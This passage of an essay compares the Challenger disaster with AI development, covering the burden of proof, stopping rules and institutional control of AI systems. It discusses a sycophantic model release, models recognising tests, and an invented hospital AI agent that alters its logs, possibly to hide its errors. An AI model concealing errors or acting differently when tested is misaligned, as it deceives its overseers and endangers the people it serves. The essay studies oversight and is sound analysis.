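A limit on loss would push developers toward more reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own. They could also spend the time below the limit finding better ways to train, and then improve very quickly once allowed past it. The shuttle program had a similar problem with Mulloy's 40°F limit, which applied to the propellant and gave NASA almost no information about the rubber.

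Kaplan's objection doesn't rule out limits based on several measurements, which Pachocki had also suggested. A developer might have to stop if a model crossed a limit on loss, on cyberattacks, or on how much AI research it could do on its own. Such a rule would be harder to evade, but someone would still have to judge whether the developer understood and monitored its models well enough to continue. In Pachocki's version, companies adopt the limits individually, so unless they agree to an outside judge, each will presumably decide for itself when it has done enough to cross one.

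## How far the Challenger comparison applies to AI

Several writers have argued that AI could go wrong for the same reasons as Challenger. They disagree about what follows. Most of their evidence is about past disasters, and much less of it is about the companies that build AI.

### Who makes the comparison

Price wrote his paper after the journal *Nature* ran a 2023 editorial urging people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". He cites the O-ring warning as an example of one that managers should have heeded even if they thought a disaster unlikely. He argues that AI deserves the same caution because many of the field's leading scientists are worried about it. Their concern supports his complaint about *Nature*, but it isn't evidence of how AI companies make decisions.

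Price acknowledges that the cases differ. Boisjoly and his colleagues were experts on the exact part that failed, and they were objecting to a launch the next morning. The AI researchers he cites were worried about machines that nobody had built yet. The cases have since become more alike, because developers now test particular models for particular dangers shortly before releasing them.

Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) make the most detailed comparison in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*. They study Challenger, the 1979 Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the 737 MAX crashes. They find that four conditions came before these disasters and are also present in AI development: pressure to produce, false assurance from past success, organizational structures that keep warnings from the people who decide, and overseers who lose their independence.

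Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that their three cases all ended badly, so they can't show how many organizations meet the same conditions and never have a disaster. Their evidence for a reversed burden of proof in AI is thin. They write that people arguing for caution must now overcome those arguing for speed, but three of the four works they cite for this appeared between 2014 and 2018. Those three could contain predictions of such a shift at today's AI companies, but not observations of it. Barkett and colleagues also state as fact that NASA reversed the burden of proof, but the record only partly supports this claim.

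*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) draws a different lesson from Challenger, treating it as an organization's failure to put together what its people already knew. The paper applies this lesson to AI systems already in use, such as a program that selected patients for extra care. The program used past spending to estimate how ill people were, so it underestimated the needs of Black patients, who had spent less on care for the same conditions.

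Kroll and colleagues reject the debate about AI wiping out humanity, which they think distracts from failures like this one. Someone can therefore accept that AI companies resemble NASA without accepting that their products might kill everyone. The comparison is about how organizations handle warnings and can't show how dangerous AI is.

### What AI companies share with NASA

The best-documented parallel is a fairly minor failure. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive plans. Before the release, automated tests had looked good and a small trial suggested that users liked the new version, but some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the company decided to release the update based on the users' reactions, and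 that this was "the wrong call".

Like Boisjoly, the testers couldn't quantify their concern. They had identified the fault less precisely than he had, since they were mostly worried about the model's tone. Afterwards OpenAI promised to block launches based on such concerns even when the numbers looked good, which lowers the standard of proof for stopping. OpenAI could also undo its mistake, and it began a full rollback three days after finishing the release. The rollback took about 24 hours.

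Past success is as weak an argument for the safety of AI as it was for the safety of the shuttle. If each year counts as one trial, four years without a catastrophe since ChatGPT's release in November 2022 are consistent, at 95 percent confidence, with a yearly risk as high as 53 percent. Four cold shuttle flights without a loss gave the same limit. The true risk may be far lower, but we can't establish that from the record. The calculation also treats the years as alike, which favors AI because the models keep gaining abilities. The record is much better evidence about common faults, because a fault that harmed one user in 10,000 would soon show up among millions of users.

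Schedule pressure is probably stronger in AI. NASA launched Challenger in 1986 even though the space race had largely ended, while AI companies have several close competitors and enormous bills. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that Anthropic alone made agreements for up to $517 billion of computing power in eleven months.

That probably has some effect, but it is hard to trace to a particular decision. Barkett and colleagues point to safety researchers who resigned and complained that products came first. Those complaints are evidence, but they leave out the views of researchers who were satisfied with their company's safety work.

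Mulloy waived the launch constraint on the boosters six times, and the officials who ran the two highest levels of review did not know. AI companies more often rewrite their limits than waive them, and they usually publish the new version, which at least lets outsiders object. Barkett and colleagues suggest distinguishing learning from drift by checking whether revisions follow new safety findings or a competitor's moves.

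Anthropic's record in 2026 is mixed by that test. In February it made its promise to delay depend on what competitors do, but in November it postponed a model's training in order to improve security and alignment first. These two decisions are too few to judge the company by.

The people who check AI models depend on the companies that build them, much as Thiokol depended on Marshall. Rosenbacke and colleagues compare the evaluators Anthropic has promised to admit with bank supervisors. A bank doesn't control its supervisor's pay, and the supervisor can escalate from questions to warnings to orders, and can freeze a product. Anthropic's plan gives evaluators access but not these powers.

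Such evaluators have less power than Thiokol had in one respect. Hardy promised not to launch against Thiokol's advice, but in October 2026 Rosenbacke and colleagues knew of no AI company that had named anyone outside the company who could stop anything.

### Where AI differs from a launch

Engineers could take a booster joint apart, measure the erosion and chill an O-ring to see how it behaved. Nobody can yet inspect an AI model that thoroughly, and developers often can't tell a warning sign from normal behavior. Barkett and colleagues concede that this weakens the comparison, but argue that it makes AI more worrying because people can't correct problems they can't see. The difficulty of inspecting models also makes the burden of proof more important, since neither side is likely to prove its case.

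An AI model is easier to test than the shuttle in one way, because a developer can run it millions of times, but the results may mislead if the model recognizes the tests.

A launch also has a date, so everyone knows when the last chance to object will be. Rosenbacke and colleagues admire the roll call before a rocket launch, in which one "no-go" is enough and "nobody has to win the argument". But before Challenger's launch, Thiokol said no and then lost the argument, and Rockwell's managers never used the words "no-go".

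AI development rarely has even as much of a deadline as the Challenger launch did. A release may be the last of hundreds of decisions about what to train, which tests to run and which incidents to treat as minor. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest that each company create deadlines by publishing, in advance, which checks on one model it must finish before starting the next. They call the unfinished checks "review debt". The shuttle program had a lot of review debt in January 1986, when Thiokol's seal task force was still looking for a fix.

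The most important difference may be competition. NASA could have waited for a warm day without anyone else launching a shuttle in the cold, but if one AI company stops, a competitor may build much the same thing a few months later.

The rule for stopping can allow for this. Its threshold, D / (r × L), is the cost of delay divided by the extra expected loss from a real danger, which is correct only if the delay removes all the extra risk. If it removes only a fraction f because others go ahead, the threshold becomes D / (f × r × L). With the illustrative Challenger figures, an f of one-tenth raises the threshold from 0.9 percent to about 9 percent.

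The value of f depends on what is being stopped. A company that switches off its own faulty system may remove nearly all the danger from that system, whatever its competitors do, but a company that pauses research that five companies are pursuing may remove very little. Competition is therefore a much better argument against a lone pause in development than against shutting down a faulty system. Competitors can raise f by agreeing to stop together and checking on one another. Rosenbacke and colleagues recall that in 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to let each other's inspectors onto their missile sites.

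Delay also does more harm when people need the product. Waiting a day to launch Challenger would have cost NASA money and caused some embarrassment, but delaying an AI system that helps doctors could lead to deaths, as slow drug approvals did. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* that nobody can reliably quantify the benefits lost by restricting AI. This uncertainty is a good reason to prefer short, specific delays to open-ended ones, but a weaker reason never to delay, because nobody can reliably quantify the harm avoided either.

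### Whether a duty to prove safety would be a ban

A common objection to putting the burden of proof on developers is that nobody knows what would count as proof that an AI model is safe. A rule requiring proof beyond reasonable doubt might therefore ban every model. If regulators enforced the rule loosely, it might become thousands of pages of paperwork that only large companies could afford, or a narrow test that had little to do with the real danger.

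Price proposes the serious accident rate of commercial aviation, roughly one in 10 million flights, as a crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from AI that could threaten the human species. Showing directly, at 95 percent confidence, that an AI system meets this limit would take about 30 million trials without a failure. It isn't clear what would count as a trial, and nobody can test whether a dangerous model threatens humanity by releasing it 30 million times.

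One reply to this objection is that who bears the burden of proof is a separate question from how much proof is required. Drug makers bear the burden, but regulators approve drugs on the evidence of good trials, without requiring certainty. For AI, the standard of proof could rise with a model's abilities and how widely a company wants to use it.

Barkett and colleagues recommend releasing a model in stages and moving to the next stage only with positive evidence of safety. They contrast this with a staged release that continues unless someone shows that a stage has failed. They would give the power to halt a release to people independent of those releasing the model.

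Releasing an AI model in stages helps only if the danger appears on a small scale first. Good behavior with a thousand users and no access to their bank accounts doesn't show how the model would behave with a million users and full access to their accounts.

Another reply is to set limits in advance. Stock exchanges halt trading when prices fall by a set amount, so nobody has to prove during a panic that a crash is coming. The capability limits that OpenAI proposed in November would work similarly. But Rosenbacke and colleagues concede that a fixed rule only moves the judgment to whoever sets and measures the limit.

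A limit can be useful even if nobody fully understands the danger. Lund chose 53°F because no shuttle had flown with colder joints, and he didn't claim to know the temperature at which they would fail. An AI developer could likewise refuse to give a model more access than it had in tests.

Neither reply would allow every system to be released. If nobody could offer even moderate evidence that a very dangerous system was safe, the rule would keep it off the market indefinitely, and critics could fairly call that a ban. It is harder to say whether anyone should release such a system without that evidence.

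### The dispute over evidence-based policy

Opponents of SB 1047, California's 2024 AI safety bill, argued that its supporters had not met the burden of proof. Representative Zoe Lofgren and others wrote that there was little scientific evidence of advanced models causing mass casualties. Governor Newsom called for an approach based on "empirical evidence and science" when he vetoed the bill.

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) replies that requiring too much evidence before acting can prevent people from collecting it. Companies choose what to disclose, some harms are hard to measure, and there is no data on disasters that have never happened. The paper uses Challenger to illustrate this last problem, but mentions only the orbiter's own nine earlier launches. The record of the booster joints covered 24 flights and was just as misleading.

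They distinguish two kinds of regulation. *Substantive* rules limit what developers can do with AI, and a lack of evidence may be a fair reason to postpone them. *Process* rules govern how developers work, such as by requiring them to register models, assess risks and report incidents. A lack of evidence is a reason to adopt process rules, because they produce evidence. In the shuttle program, uncertainty about cold O-rings justified giving Boisjoly the temperature data he had asked for, even if it might not have justified grounding the fleet for years.

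Casper and colleagues also compare recent statements about AI with older ones about tobacco and climate change. In 1965 a cancer doctor told Congress not to act on smoking without "reasonably positive evidence". The resemblance is uncomfortable, but people could have used the same words against scares that turned out to be false.

The two sides are closer than this suggests, because Rishi Bommasani and sixteen co-authors, whom Casper and colleagues criticize, asked for a high standard of evidence only for "highly committal" policies. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) takes a middle position. It counts as evidence both observed harms and predictions based on technical methods and historical experience. By that definition, Thompson's tests of cold rings between metal plates were evidence before any joint had failed.

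Narayanan and Kapoor put more of the burden of proof on those who want restrictions. They call catastrophic misalignment a *speculative* risk, meaning that further research might show the true risk to be zero. They think estimates of its probability have no sound basis because there is no set of similar past events and no precise model to base them on. They add that a democratic government should not restrict people's freedom because of beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

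*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a follow-up from the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that a restriction needs stronger justification when it aims to prevent harm that hasn't happened, burdens companies for what others do with their products, or bypasses normal lawmaking. It favors spending on resilience instead, such as screening orders for synthetic biology and helping hospitals defend their computers. It also argues that competitors can match the most advanced models within months, so restricting access gains little time.

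Their case for resilience is strong, because it would help whether or not AI turns out to be catastrophic. Their objection to probabilities is less convincing as a reason to leave AI alone. Nobody had a reliable probability that a joint would fail at 29°F, but NASA still had to launch or wait. Price likewise argues that when people can't avoid a choice, they have to work with experts' rough estimates. The argument about freedom applies to governments, not to a company deciding what to do about its own system.

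Narayanan and Kapoor expect companies to deal with misbehavior early. They imagine a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible, and write that ignoring traffic laws or trying to steal would lead to "immediate shutdown and redesign". That is plausible for an obvious theft, but companies are likely to find it much harder to agree on a shutdown when the signs are ambiguous. Inspectors found a badly eroded O-ring after the second shuttle flight, and NASA flew with the same basic joint for four more years.

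### An invented shutdown decision

Suppose 400 hospitals use an AI agent to order drugs and assign beds. An engineer at the company that makes the agent checks 40,000 activity logs and finds twelve that the agent altered after making a mistake. This could be a harmless bug, or the agent could have learned to hide its errors. She can't reproduce the behavior and wants to switch the agent off everywhere for a week while her team investigates.

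Assume that if the agent is hiding errors, there is a 20 percent chance that it will cause a failure that week and kill 500 people. Assume also that switching it off for the week would kill two people, because hospital staff are used to the agent and would make mistakes without it. With these figures, a week's shutdown is worthwhile if there is more than a 2 percent chance that the agent is hiding errors.

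**The engineer must prove danger.** Her manager asks how likely it is that the agent is hiding errors, and she doesn't know. A colleague finds similar altered logs from an older version that ran for a year without hurting anyone, which reassures the others. She needs hospital records to investigate further, but nobody else has a reason to hurry the request. The agent keeps running, and the next twelve altered logs will probably seem normal, whatever the cause. If the cause is a bug, the company has spared the hospitals a needless shutdown that would have killed two people, but if the agent is hiding errors, hundreds may die.

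**The company must prove safety.** The company shuts the agent down that afternoon, and the managers now want the hospital records as much as the engineer does. But showing that an agent is hiding nothing is hard, and the investigation takes four weeks. If the cause was a bug, the shutdown has killed eight people. Some hospitals switch to a competitor's agent that nobody has checked as carefully. To avoid going through this again, the managers start defining suspicious behavior more narrowly.

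A third option may be better than either. Suppose the company can make hospital staff approve every order, which removes 80 percent of the risk but causes delays that kill an average of 0.3 people a week. The table gives the expected deaths in the first week.

| Chance that the agent is hiding errors | Keep running | Require staff approval | Switch off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1 | 0.32 | 2 |
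| 2% | 2 | 0.7 | 2 |
| 10% | 10 | 2.3 | 2 |

Staff approval is the best choice if the chance is between about 0.4 and 8.5 percent, and many vague but reasonable worries probably fall in that range. The company could let any engineer who explains a suspicion impose it for a few days, but require stronger evidence for a complete shutdown. The company would have to explain the altered logs before restoring full service. However, the calculation uses invented numbers, and approval would remove much less risk if busy nurses clicked "yes" without reading the orders.

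### Why an off switch is not enough

The company in this example could cut the agent's power at any time. Rosenbacke and colleagues call this technical control and distinguish it from institutional control, which requires particular people to have the information, authority, independence and time to use the switch. Perez (2026) similarly argues in *The Law of Stop* that a stop button needs rules about who may press it, what evidence justifies pressing it and whose knowledge counts. NASA was able to hold Challenger's countdown, but the people who could have ordered a hold never heard Thiokol's objection.

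People may fail to press a stop button even when it is simple and anyone is allowed to use it. Perez describes how a man fell at the bottom of an escalator near Boston in February 2026 and his shirt tightened around his throat. Passengers walked past for more than 20 minutes without pressing the marked stop button, and he died ten days later.

Training doesn't always solve the problem. Airlines tell pilots to abandon a landing if the approach is unstable, but the Flight Safety Foundation has found that pilots do so in only about 3 percent of unstable approaches.

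According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), people who say that anyone can simply turn off an AI assume that someone will identify the danger in time, that the dangerous activity is on machines they can reach, and that stopping it won't create a greater hazard. In the hospital example, the company can reach the machines, but its staff disagree about whether there is a danger, and the hospitals now depend on the agent.

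Something similar has already happened at OpenAI. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that on-call staff investigated a warning about agents in a test and decided not to stop the test, and that OpenAI later conceded it could have responded earlier.

Perez used two language models to classify 1,213 incidents of AI harm and found that nobody had stopped the system in about 80 percent of them. Where a stop had been possible, the obstacle for economic, social and informational harms was mostly a lack of legal or institutional authority. For physical harms and AI agents, it was mostly a lack of technical means. The 80 percent figure probably exaggerates how rarely people stop AI systems, because the incidents exclude systems that people stopped before they did harm.

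Someone with the authority to stop an AI system can do so quickly and on disputed evidence. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, citing a way around their safeguards. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. The government disclosed no specific national security finding. Anthropic objected that the weakness was narrow and already known, and that nobody had shown any harm. It trained a filter to block the weakness, and Fable 5 was available worldwide again on 1 July.

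The government used an export-control power for this because the United States had no law designed for stopping AI systems. Perez examined forty laws and policies on AI from several countries and found that only seven had binding requirements on stopping, and none fully explained when a system could start again. That omission could discourage people from stopping a system. A manager would probably agree more readily to the engineer's shutdown if both knew what evidence would end it.
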